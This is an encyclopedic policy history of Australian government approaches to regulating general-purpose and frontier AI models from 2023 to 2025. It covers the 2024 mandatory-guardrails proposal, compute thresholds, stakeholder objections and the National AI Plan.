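# How Australia's Department of Industry has treated general-purpose and frontier AI models

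## 2023 to January 2024: the government says its laws do not cover frontier models

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR, or "the department") is the Australian federal ministry that wrote the national government's main policy papers on AI safety between 2023 and 2025. Other agencies handle privacy, copyright and online safety, but in its submission to a 2024 review of the Online Safety Act, the department described itself as "leading coordination of the whole-of-government effort" on safe and responsible AI. Ed Husic was its minister from June 2022 to May 2025.

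The government has more than once changed its policy on general-purpose AI models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes. In January 2024 it acknowledged that Australian law did not sufficiently address frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In September 2024 the department proposed ten mandatory guardrails, or legal duties, that would have applied to all general-purpose models. In December 2025 the government went back to relying on existing law, and in November 2026 the Prime Minister announced duties for frontier AI companies.

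### Regulating a use and regulating a model

Governments can regulate how people use AI, or they can regulate the AI models themselves. A rule about use might require any hospital that diagnoses patients with AI to check the results, whichever software it bought. A rule about models, such as a duty to test whether a new model helps people make weapons, falls on the developer, the company that builds or adapts the model, and can apply before anybody has chosen a use for it. The choice matters little for older, narrow systems, such as programs that only read number plates, but it matters more for a large language model, which can draft letters, write software and explain a blood test.

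Australia gets nearly all its most capable models from abroad, which makes the choice harder. Rules about use apply to the deployer, the Australian business or agency that uses the model to provide a service. But the deployer did not train the model and usually has little ability to find or remove a dangerous capability in it. The developer is better able to do this, but is in another country. To influence the developer, Australia can set conditions on supplying models in its market, or it can rely on the developer's home government and on international agreements.

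### The June 2023 discussion paper

On 1 June 2023 the department opened a public consultation with a discussion paper called *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. It proposed a "risk-based" scheme, in which the duties on an AI application grow with the harm it could do. A summary in King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, a law firm's briefing, gives the three levels:

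| Risk level | Impact | Conditions on use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, general explanation, user training | Spam filters; chess programs; chatbots that direct consumers to service options |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, extra risk management | Preliminary credit checks on business borrowers; generative AI that assesses teachers and students; chatbots that direct citizens to emergency services |
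| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment with outside peer review, published explanations, extra risk management | Surgical robots; real-time decisions in self-driving cars |

Every example is a use of AI. Chatbots appear at two levels, and one language model could power both, so the scheme had no obvious place for the model itself. The department had noticed this difficulty. *Mind the Gap* (2023), a briefing by another law firm, Cornwalls, lists the 20 consultation questions. In question 19, the department asked how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, and in question 20, whether it should bind developers, deployers or both. It did not offer its own answer to either question. The Australian Government's description of the consultation paper also excludes national security and purely military uses of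 AI but includes AI with both civilian and military uses, which left some of the gravest possible misuse only partly in scope.

### Gradient Institute's objection

Gradient Institute, an independent nonprofit that researches and audits AI systems, thought the scheme handled uses of AI badly and missed the danger from models altogether. Its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), separates "application risk", which comes from using AI in a particular setting, from "development risk", which exists before anyone applies the model.

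The institute argued that a single level of application risk cannot describe a system. A program might be very likely to discriminate unfairly but very unlikely to spread misinformation, and a safeguard against one harm may do nothing about the other. It said preset tiers would therefore leave some risks uncontrolled and impose pointless burdens elsewhere. The institute preferred to apply, clarify and update existing laws in areas such as medicine, privacy and discrimination.

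McCalman and colleagues devoted most of their submission to frontier models. They argued that a large model's capabilities emerge, often abruptly, as developers increase training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), rather than being designed one by one. Nobody can list the capabilities in advance, and tests before release can miss some. Researchers had already found dangerous ones in released models, including the ability to help make chemical weapons and pandemic-class agents. A missed capability may surface when somebody types a prompt that no tester tried. A regulator could in theory restrict users to prompts that testers had already checked, but McCalman and colleagues pointed out that the model would then be just a lookup table. They concluded that controls have to apply during development.

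The institute wanted developers to demonstrate, before release, that a frontier model posed no danger to public safety, much as drug makers must. If testing cannot rule out hidden capabilities, a strict reading of this duty would block every frontier model, which the institute said it did not want. It left the hardest question, where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable models, to future safety standards.

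Its recommendations followed the same split:

- Apply existing sector-specific and general laws to AI uses, with guidance and updates where AI creates new risks.
- Set up an expert body to help existing regulators and advise the government.
- For frontier models, invest in safety standards and ways of verifying compliance, lead an international effort to adopt them (perhaps through a UN General Assembly resolution), and put compatible standards and enforcement in place in Australia.

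In Question 19, the department asked how to fit language models into a scheme of risk levels, which weakens the charge that it had ignored general-purpose models. But the department took the scheme for granted, so the question does not answer the institute's main point.

Others objected to the tone as much as the design. Good Ancestors Policy, in *Safe and Responsible AI*, worried that the government "may be disregarding" catastrophic risk (very large or irreversible harm) in pursuit of economic benefit. The advocacy group Australians For AI Safety, in *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, accused Husic of dismissing such harms as "darkly negative". In November 2023, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, the minister doubted that "the robots will take over" and said AI-generated misinformation was the more likely worry.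 He also reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough.

### The Bletchley commitments

Husic gave that interview from Britain, where Australia, the European Union and 27 other countries had just signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI Safety Summit. The signatories accepted that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of them (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

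Australia backed an annual State of the Science report on frontier AI, and Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, was on the panel overseeing it. Australia also joined a smaller group of governments and companies that agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Australia would share expertise with the new British AI Safety Institute, which was to evaluate models that leading companies were still developing.

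Australian experts disagreed about the summit's priorities. *Australia signs international AI declaration* (Scimex, 2023) collects comments on the declaration. Johanna Weaver of the Australian National University called the focus on frontier models warranted, so long as it did not displace work on the safety and fairness of less powerful systems already in use. She thought the testing agreement was significant but gave few specifics. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney, gave the declaration two stars out of five for its "existential risk rhetoric" and preferred the broader executive order the US President had issued that week.

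### What the government admitted in January 2024

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. The department had received over 500 submissions, 448 of which it had published by November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2023). About a fifth came from individuals. Almost all submissions asked the government to act on AI's harms. Industry groups mostly wanted stronger existing laws, while consumer and academic groups leaned towards new ones.

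The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) sorts the risks people had raised into five groups: technical risks, unpredictability and opacity, domain-specific risks, systemic risks and unforeseen risks. The systemic risks include "highly capable and potentially dangerous frontier models" and the growing accessibility of generative AI, which submitters feared could cause harm at a new scale and speed. Many submitters had asked for preventive ("ex-ante") regulation, which applies before harm occurs, both in high-risk settings and for frontier models.

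After reporting other people's views, the government gave its own finding that the current regulatory framework "does not sufficiently address" the risks of AI, particularly high-risk applications in legitimate settings, "and frontier models". Later proposals built on this admission, but the government gave little analysis to support it. It cited the submissions, work across government and discussions at forums like the summit. Its examples of unclear law concerned deepfakes, clinical safety and copyright. In another passage, it wrote only that the framework "likely" falls short on known risks.

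The government's promise on frontier and general-purpose models was a single sentence accepting "the need to consider specific obligations" for them, which could apply to both developers and deployers. The next sentence is about working with international partners on safety mechanisms and testing.

The government also said it would "consider" guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, where harm could be serious and hard to undo. In this case, however, it said it would consult on the case for mandatory guardrails and the form they should take. It would also work on voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, set up a temporary expert group, look for ways to strengthen existing laws, and ask the National AI Centre to develop a voluntary AI Safety Standard with industry. The government did not mention frontier models in any of these domestic actions. Husic did not mention them either in the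 accompanying release, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, which describes the response as "targeted towards the use of AI in high-risk settings".

Frontier risk appears among the international actions, where the government said it would carry out its Bletchley commitments. Its strongest language, "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI", is also about international work, under a principle headed "A trusted international partner". The $75.7 million for AI that the government cited, from a budget that predated the consultation, went instead to AI adoption by small and medium-sized businesses, the National AI Centre and graduate programs.

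### Was the division reasonable?

Australia had decent reasons to treat frontier risk as an international matter. It had no frontier developers, so a duty on those who train frontier models would have applied to almost nobody in the country. The Bletchley signatories had agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", and Gradient Institute, despite its criticism, also thought an exclusively national approach inadequate. Foreign companies may skip a small market with unusual rules, and King & Wood Mallesons had warned in 2023 that Australia could end up in the "too hard" basket. The EU had only agreed in December 2023 to put dedicated rules for general-purpose models in its AI Act, so waiting a few months would have shown Australia what its own rules had to be compatible with.

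These reasons explain why the standards would be written abroad, but they do much less to excuse the lack of any plan at home. The government noted that developers can build overseas models into Australian applications. Countries routinely set safety conditions on imported products, such as medicines, that they do not make themselves. Under the Bletchley agenda, each country was also to build its own risk-based policies, including tools for safety testing and public-sector expertise, neither of which requires a large local AI company. Husic had said in November that the government would examine "safety testing of AI locally", yet in January the government described the testing institutes that Britain and the United States were setting up and announced none of its own. It eventually announced one, and by July 2026 the minister Andrew Charlton could report that an Australian institute was testing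 the most powerful models.

Most commentators in January 2024 paid more attention to how AI is used than to the models themselves. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Australian Government announces mandatory regulation for high risk AI* (2024), thought that targeted duties for high-risk AI, with voluntary measures for the rest, struck "a good balance". It added that Australia's aims might differ from those of other countries because its mix of AI developers and users differs. Geoff Webb of Monash University, in Cyber Daily's *Industry responds to government's AI consultation interim response* (2024), called the focus on high-risk applications sensible. Lisa Given of RMIT University thought it proportionate to start with areas where the potential harms are already known, such as hiring, and areas where people's lives may be at risk, such as medical diagnosis.

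Critics mostly found the government's response thin. In *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh called it "a little light and a little late", with few concrete steps and too little investment. Niusha Shafiabady of Charles Sturt University told Cyber Daily that the government's paper "lacks the long-term threats altogether". That is an overstatement, since the paper mentions risks to humanity, and Shafiabady's own examples were schooling and jobs. Neither critic discussed the gap between the finding on frontier models and the list of actions.

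King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024) did pick out the sentence on frontier and general-purpose models. It too called the response "light on detail", and its only examples of what the obligations might be were the US executive order's reporting duties and the EU's draft rules. But it treated the sentence as part of the work on mandatory guardrails, although the government's list of actions did not put it there. The department took the same view when it published its proposals in September 2024.

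## September 2024: the proposal to apply mandatory guardrails to all general-purpose models

On 5 September 2024 Husic and the department released the *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*, which set out the ten guardrails for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The government had kept frontier models separate from this work in January, but the department now proposed treating general-purpose AI (GPAI) models as one of two kinds of high-risk AI. It also asked the public 16 questions about the whole scheme.

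The department argued that most existing laws apply to deployers and take effect only after harm, which leaves a gap while developers are training models. It thought lawsuits were too slow for harms that can spread quickly or prove catastrophic, and pointed to food, drug and chemical safety, where regulators act before they are certain of the danger. A temporary expert group had advised the department. Its members included Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of Gradient Institute, according to the institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024).

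### Two routes to "high-risk"

The first route depends on how people use an AI system. Organisations would judge each known or foreseeable use against six principles:

- (a) harm to a person's human rights
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
- (d) harm to groups, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
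- (e) harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law
- (f) the severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e)

Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, for example, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. A general-purpose model could count as high-risk in this way if somebody used it to screen applicants.

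The second route depends on the model. People can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never planned, and new abilities can emerge as developers add data and computing power. The department reasoned that by the time anyone could foresee a particular harm, it might be too late to prevent it. Because the principles only work for foreseeable uses, the department proposed applying the guardrails to "all GPAI models".

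Gradient Institute made a similar argument in 2023, but about frontier models. Extending it to every model is harder to justify. A small language model also has uses that nobody has foreseen, but if the model is weak, few of them can do much damage.

### The Canadian definition and the foreign rules

The department defined a GPAI model as one "capable of being used, or capable of being adapted for use" for many purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. It adapted this wording from amendments that Canada's industry minister proposed in November 2023 to a bill called the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The department liked the definition because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its developer intended.

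The department's paper compares three sets of foreign rules:

| Jurisdiction | Models covered | Duties | Status in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | All general-purpose models | Data measures, assessment of foreseeable harms, a plain-language description, tests of safeguards, human oversight | Bill before Parliament |
| European Union | All general-purpose models, with a stricter tier for those posing "systemic risk" | A minimum set for all; further duties, such as reporting serious incidents, for the stricter tier | AI Act passed; general-purpose rules to apply a year after it took effect |
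| United States | Models above certain thresholds | Reporting and sharing information with the government | Executive order issued in October 2023 |

The department wanted Australia's rules to match other countries', but these three sets of rules differed. The department leaned towards Canada's, which was the broadest and the only one neither passed nor in force. Britain's new government had said in July that it would legislate for developers of "the most powerful" models.

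### What a developer would have to do

The ten guardrails, in brief, would require organisations to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process
2. manage risks
3. protect AI systems and govern their data
4. test models and monitor systems in use
5. make human oversight possible
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates content
7. let affected people challenge outcomes
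8. share information along the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess and certify their compliance

Some of these guardrails fall mainly on deployers; the department gave developers no duty under guardrail 7, for instance. Guardrails 2, 4, 8 and 10 show more of what the scheme would have meant for a company that trains models.

Under guardrail 2, the developer would have to find and reduce risks before anyone used the model. It would be responsible for flaws in the model itself, such as bias and security weaknesses, and for the risks of all its customers' foreseeable uses, while each customer would assess only the risks of its own use. A developer that found severe risks might have to reconsider a use, but the department set no level of risk at which the developer would have to stop.

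Guardrail 4 comes closest to what Gradient Institute had asked for. Before release, developers of general-purpose models would have to look for dangerous or emergent capabilities through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They would also have to evaluate the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data and its architecture, and keep monitoring it after release. Again, the department did not specify a result that would bar a model from the market.

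Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), in a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, pointed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies had made in Seoul that May. The companies promised, among other things, to set a threshold of unacceptable risk and not to deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep it below that threshold, but Farthing and colleagues found it largely unclear where the threshold lies. They suggested an extra guardrail requiring a plan for decommissioning AI systems, perhaps with an emergency "kill switch", an idea Husic had also raised after the paper came out.

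Under guardrail 8, a developer would tell deployers about the model's data sources, main design decisions, capabilities, limits and risks, while protecting trade secrets. Deployers would report serious failures to the developer. Neither would have to pass those reports to the government under this guardrail.

Guardrail 10 would require an assessment of compliance before release, and again after significant changes. The department left open who would do it: the developer, an outside auditor or a regulator. Farthing and colleagues thought self-assessment alone would not be enough, and suggested auditors for most high-risk systems and regulators for the riskiest. The Australian Information Industry Association, the technology industry's peak body, opposed compulsory outside audits in *Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024). Both considered AI auditing immature,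 but the association therefore preferred to trust capable companies' internal processes, while Farthing and colleagues wanted the audit system built. For frontier models, Farthing and colleagues have the better case, because the developer holds nearly all the information and has a financial interest in the release.

Guardrail 9 would also require organisations that train the largest and most advanced general-purpose models to tell the Australian Government about those training runs if the models might develop dangerous new capabilities. This was the only duty the department reserved for something like frontier models. The department gave no test for deciding which models those were.

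### Which models would the proposal have caught?

In question 7, the department asked how it might identify high-risk models. It suggested using the principles, advice from a scientific panel, or a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations, as in the EU AI Act, or 10^26, as in the US executive order.

A common estimate of the compute needed to train a large language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

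Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Three illustrative models show how much depends on the choice of test:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Meets the definition? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
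|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^22 | Yes | No | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

If the mandatory guardrails applied to all general-purpose models, the developer of the smallest of the three models would face the same ten guardrails as the developer of the largest, which took a thousand times as much compute to train. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover only the largest model, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover none of them.

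However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the lower threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, but nothing about the model would change abruptly at that point. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold. The Australian Information Industry Association complained that the EU was confusing computing capacity with risk and that its threshold may soon be obsolete. The department was less critical, writing that capability and compute "can be a significant predictor of risk". That supports using a threshold to decide which models to examine first, and then testing them.

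The paper's glossary also contains a small error. It defines FLOPS as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, while the thresholds in question 7 are total operations for a whole training run. A law would have to distinguish the two.

### Inconsistencies in the proposal

When the department introduced the second route, it wrote that this category "relates only to advanced, highly-capable GPAI models", but later in the same chapter it proposed to cover all GPAI models. Readers' accounts of the proposal differ. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2024) described a category for advanced and highly capable models, whereas the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Regulating AI* reports that all general-purpose systems would automatically have to comply.

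The consultation questions left the matter even more open. In question 6, the department asked whether the guardrails should apply to all GPAI models. In question 11, it asked how to adapt them for "low-risk and high-risk GPAI models", although under its own proposal no general-purpose model would count as low-risk. It also invited views on a smaller or different set of guardrails for these models. The department had stated a preference for covering every model but had not made a final decision.

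Guardrail 2 fits badly with the argument for the second route. The department included general-purpose models because nobody can foresee all their risks, yet the guardrail's stated aim is to deal with "known or foreseeable risks". Other parts of the scheme partly address this problem. Developers would need ways to identify new risks, guardrail 4 would require them to look for emergent capabilities, and deployers would have to monitor for unexpected problems. These measures help only if testers find the capability before release or if the first harm is small enough to learn from, and the department offered no rule for other cases.

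### Weapons, agents and loss of control

The department listed "potential for catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation" among its reasons for preventive regulation in Australia. This went further than the government had in January, when it mentioned catastrophic risk mostly in passages on international work. The department did not explain which weapons it meant or how a model might help someone make them.

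The department wrote more about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. It judged their abilities limited or at an early stage, but noted that some researchers expected them to become able to act on their own. It defined loss of control as automated processes departing from the limits humans have set, and said the likelihood and severity remained unclear because research was scarce. It also expected more accidents as people used agents more widely.

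The proposals paper gives far more space to bias, deepfakes and election interference than to weapons and loss of control, with named incidents and references, partly because those harms had already happened. The proposed duties have the same emphasis. Guardrail 5, on human oversight, is mostly about staff who can interpret a system's output and reverse its decisions, which would be little help against a system that resisted correction. The scheme relied mainly on adversarial testing and the disclosure of training runs to address weapons and loss of control.

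### Objections to the scope

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* questioned the department's distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI. The department had defined narrow AI as a system that cannot serve a broader range of problems "without being re-designed", and the bank could not see how redesigning a model differed from adapting one. Its example was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that classifies flowers. Someone could rework the model to classify trees, and on a literal reading of the definition it would then be general-purpose.

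The bank was right that the definition has no lower limit, although a regulator would be unlikely to pursue a flower classifier. The EU's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. The employers' association Ai Group (2024) had a similar worry about models that many industries use but that can do very little. It found the inclusion of general-purpose models understandable, given their unforeseen risks, and asked for clearer indicators of which of them were high-risk.

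The Australian Information Industry Association opposed treating all general-purpose models as high-risk by default, citing customer-service chatbots and small language models as low-risk examples. These are fair counterexamples to the broad proposal, but the association's alternative is too narrow because it would count a system as high-risk only where there is a "clear and imminent threat of harm". Nobody could show that about a newly trained model whose capabilities were still unknown, so the test would not address the problem that the second route was meant to solve.

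The University of Sydney asked whether the department meant the guardrails to cover every system built on a general-purpose model or only the models themselves. The university ran several of its own chatbots and agents, which it did not think risky enough to need legislation. In one passage the department wrote that the guardrails would apply to AI in high-risk settings "and GPAI models", which suggests that they would not cover an ordinary chatbot. However, the department's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model, so a university that fine-tuned an open model, by training it further on its own material, might have taken on a developer's duties. The department knew of this difficulty and asked how much a deployer should be able to change before it became a developer.

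The Productivity Commission, the government's own economic adviser, raised a more basic objection. In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it argued that rules based on hypothetical uses of general-purpose models would be either ineffective, because the harms are unknown, or too restrictive. It preferred to "wait and see" and deal with real risks as they emerged. It also wanted regulators to compare AI with what would happen without it, so they would judge a self-driving car against a competent human driver rather than a world free of accidents.

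That comparison is sensible for cars and medical tools. Waiting works less well where the first serious harm could be very large or irreversible, a case the commission did not address. Its warning against rules peculiar to Australia was better founded, and it thought the country would usually do best to follow international standards. ITIF's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), from an American technology-policy think tank, adds that companies had delayed or withheld new models in Europe because of European rules. ITIF also objected that the department treated AI as the main source of risk and ignored existing problems in public policy.

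Not everyone wanted the scheme narrowed. The federal privacy regulator, the OAIC, broadly supported the department's definition of high-risk AI and the content of the guardrails. Farthing and colleagues, including Edward Santow, a member of the department's own expert group, wrote that their institute had not yet reached a view on general-purpose models and looked to specialists such as Gradient Institute. Science & Technology Australia (2024), which represents scientists and technologists, asked the government to fund the research needed to assess general-purpose models well.

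### What safety advocates wanted

The advocacy group Good Ancestors was more positive than it had been in 2023. Its *Mandatory Guardrails* calls the new paper a "substantial increase in maturity" and welcomes its references to weaponisation, loss of control and accidents involving agents. The group supported meaningful duties for frontier developers and thought guardrail 2 could make a real difference at leading AI companies.

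Its main criticism was that a single set of guardrails for all models, developers and deployers would regulate too much, too little, or both. Industry had already complained about overregulation. A university chatbot and a frontier model need different treatment, because duties light enough for the chatbot may do little about the frontier model. The EU's two-tier approach, which the department had described in its own paper, was one possible solution. However, Good Ancestors disagreed with the Productivity Commission about Australia's influence, and urged the country to be "courageous" and use its domestic rules to shape global behaviour.

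*A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia*, a submission from a member of the public, went much further. It argued that nearly all the risk comes from future superintelligent systems, whatever their intended use, and that regulation should focus entirely on developing and first deploying frontier models safely. That approach would not address most of the harms the department had documented, including discriminatory hiring tools and deepfake pornography.

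### The choice of law

The kind of law Parliament passed would also affect whether any of these duties reached model developers. The department set out three options: add the guardrails to existing laws one sector at a time, pass framework legislation that other laws could adopt, or pass a new AI Act with its own regulator. It warned that the first two would be limited to the scope of existing laws, most of which apply to deployers. It judged that only the AI Act would reliably extend duties to developers across the economy.

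Farthing and colleagues thought either framework legislation or an AI Act could work if carefully drafted. The Productivity Commission ruled out an AI Act because it would likely create overlap and uncertainty, and the Australian Information Industry Association called it heavy-handed and preferred a narrow framework. Neither the Commission nor the Association explained how its preferred option would bind a foreign company that trains a frontier model but has no role in a regulated Australian sector.

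## Late 2024 to early 2026: the proposal is dropped and an AI Safety Institute is set up

In November 2024, two months after the department published its proposals, a Senate committee urged the government to adopt them in their strongest form. The Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence had been taking evidence since March. The first three of the 13 recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) were to:

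- pass a dedicated AI law for the whole economy, the broadest of the department's three options
- define high-risk AI by principles, with an open-ended list of examples
- name general-purpose models, such as large language models, on that list

### Why the senators wanted general-purpose models covered

The department had wanted to cover these models because nobody can foresee everything they might do. The committee was more concerned about the companies that make them. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the same report, criticises the companies' secrecy, their market power, their use of copyrighted and personal material without permission, and their evasive answers to the committee's questions. For example, the committee gave Google a list of 28 products and asked which supplied user data for training. Google replied that it trains only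 on publicly available data and referred the senators to its privacy policy.

The committee expected the label "high-risk" to bring stricter duties on testing, transparency and accountability. It also thought that any firm that could afford to build these models could afford to comply. That is a fair answer to Google, but not to a university that adapts a small open model. Most of the complaints were about secrecy and data, so they are a better argument for disclosure rules than for safety tests before release.

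The committee discussed frontier models, including ones that could help design chemical weapons or evade human control, and called preventing catastrophic uses "a key consideration" for regulation, but none of its recommendations dealt with frontier models separately. It also put general-purpose models on a list of high-risk uses, although a model is not a use. The department had run into the same difficulty in 2023.

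The committee was divided. In *Dissenting report*, opposition Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds wanted an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that changes to existing law could not. They thought robust principles would make a list naming general-purpose models redundant. Their argument overlooks the department's reason for covering the models separately, which was that the principles work only for foreseeable uses. Yet they also called the government's "complete inaction" on AI a disgrace. The Australian Greens regretted that the committee had not recommended an overarching strategy.

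### Canada and the United States abandon their schemes

Within a few months, two of the three foreign schemes the department had compared were gone. Canada's bill, the source of the department's definition of a general-purpose model, lapsed when the Canadian parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election. President Trump revoked the US executive order on 20 January 2025. The EU's rules remained, and those for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

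The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) surveys AI laws in the 38 OECD countries. Jurisdictions with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the OECD's economic output, and those that had passed no AI law produced 49%. The commission concluded that there was no international consensus for Australia to follow. It classed California's new law on frontier models as narrow, alongside laws in Japan, Texas and Utah, but did not examine a narrow law of that kind as an option for Australia.

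The proposal also lost its minister when Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio from Husic after the May 2025 election. The change of policy cannot easily be credited to Ayres, because the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked the Productivity Commission for its inquiry in December 2024, while Husic was still in office. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, the legal scholars Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) note instead that the government abandoned the guardrails as Trump's presidency began, though they claim only that the two events coincided.

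### The Productivity Commission's case for a pause

In an interim report in August 2025, the commission advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails. It estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*.

The commission, which had objected to the guardrails in 2024, now set out an alternative. It argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new. Fraud, discrimination and faked images all existed before, and AI mostly makes them cheaper or more common, so regulators should concentrate on the extra risk that AI adds. The commission called for a gap analysis to check, one law at a time, whether existing law already deals with that extra risk. Where there is a gap, it said, governments should first try better guidance and enforcement, then amend existing laws, then pass new laws that apply whatever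 the technology. They should write rules specifically for AI only if all of that fails.

The commission described four kinds of gap:

| Gap | Preferred response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a harm, or makes a rare one common | A law against the outcome, whatever the technology | Sexual deepfakes shared without consent |
| A law covers the harm but may not apply to AI | Clarify the law | The meaning of "manufacturer" in consumer law |
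| A law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely | Stronger enforcement or penalties | Fraud and privacy breaches |
| A law applies, but AI makes it hard to say who is liable | Depends on the case | Opaque models that make causation hard to prove |

None of these examples involves weapons or loss of control, although the commission listed both as potential harms of AI earlier in the chapter. Stronger penalties make more sense for fraud than for an attack that a government must prevent from happening even once.

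The commission had three specific objections to the guardrails:

- They ignored what existing law, or new technology-neutral law, could do.
- They would class general-purpose models above "an unspecified technical threshold" as inherently high-risk, which could capture ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.
- They regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so did not directly prevent harm.

The objection about ChatGPT partly misdescribes the proposal. The department had leaned towards covering every general-purpose model, and when it discussed thresholds, it gave two figures. It also isn't obviously a fault that the rules would have covered ChatGPT and Claude, since the companies behind them were building some of the most capable models in the world. The objection about processes is stronger, because the department had not set a test result that would block a release, but that is an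 argument for adding one.

The commission's economic argument depends on how much the guardrails would have discouraged the use of AI. The $116 billion is an estimate of what AI might add, not of what the guardrails would have cost. As evidence that regulation does harm, the commission cited studies of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which found that technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States and that half as many new apps entered the market. The commission acknowledged that most of this evidence is short-term. The GDPR also applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, so its effects are weak evidence of what a duty on a handful of frontier developers would cost.

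There was better evidence that indecision was hurting businesses. The Australian Information Industry Association told the commission that uncertainty about AI law was causing companies to "wait and see" before investing. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails, when they might arrive and who in the supply chain would be responsible. Either dropping the proposal or passing it would settle those questions.

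The commission accepted that technology-neutral law is sometimes inadequate. Its example was imported cars, whose models must meet Australian design rules before anyone can drive them on Australian roads, because general law would not protect people well enough from design defects. The commission did not extend this reasoning to frontier AI models, which are also imported. Its final recommendation allows AI-specific rules "only for use cases of AI", which seems to leave no room for duties attached to a model.

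Business groups mostly supported waiting for the gap analyses. Unions, children's advocates and digital-rights groups mostly did not, and neither did Good Ancestors or Global Shield Australia, a group concerned with global catastrophic risk. The Law Council of Australia supported the analyses but had reservations about pausing the guardrails. The Human Technology Institute suggested working on both at once, guided by a quick, high-level gap analysis. The commission replied that it would be unclear how guardrails designed before the analyses were finished would fit with other laws. This concern is reasonable for hiring software or medical devices, where several laws already apply. It matters less for a duty to test frontier models before release, because the commission identified no existing Australian law that such a duty would duplicate.

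### What the voluntary guidance asks of developers

The department also had a voluntary version of the guardrails, the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It too contained ten guardrails based on international standards for managing risk, and differed from the mandatory proposal mainly in the last one, under which organisations were to consult the people their AI affects rather than certify their compliance. According to the Productivity Commission, the voluntary guardrails covered model testing, risk planning and openness about data and copyright, so they included some expectations of developers. The commission thought the guardrails worked well as voluntary measures, and noted that many large companies already did similar things.

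In October 2025 the National AI Centre, the government's body for promoting AI in industry, released the Guidance for AI Adoption, which condenses the ten guardrails into six "essential practices". The government says the practices cover both development and deployment, but the accompanying material, such as editable AI policy templates, is mainly for small businesses and charities adopting AI. The guidance is voluntary, so a frontier developer that ignored it would face no penalty and would not have to explain why.

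### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's three goals are capturing the economic opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. In the safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government said its approach would "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks". Existing regulators would stay responsible for AI harms in their own areas and report gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute.

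The government did not mention the mandatory guardrails in this chapter, even to explain why it was no longer pursuing them. The Productivity Commission, whose final report came eight days later, welcomed the plan as a move away from the proposal.

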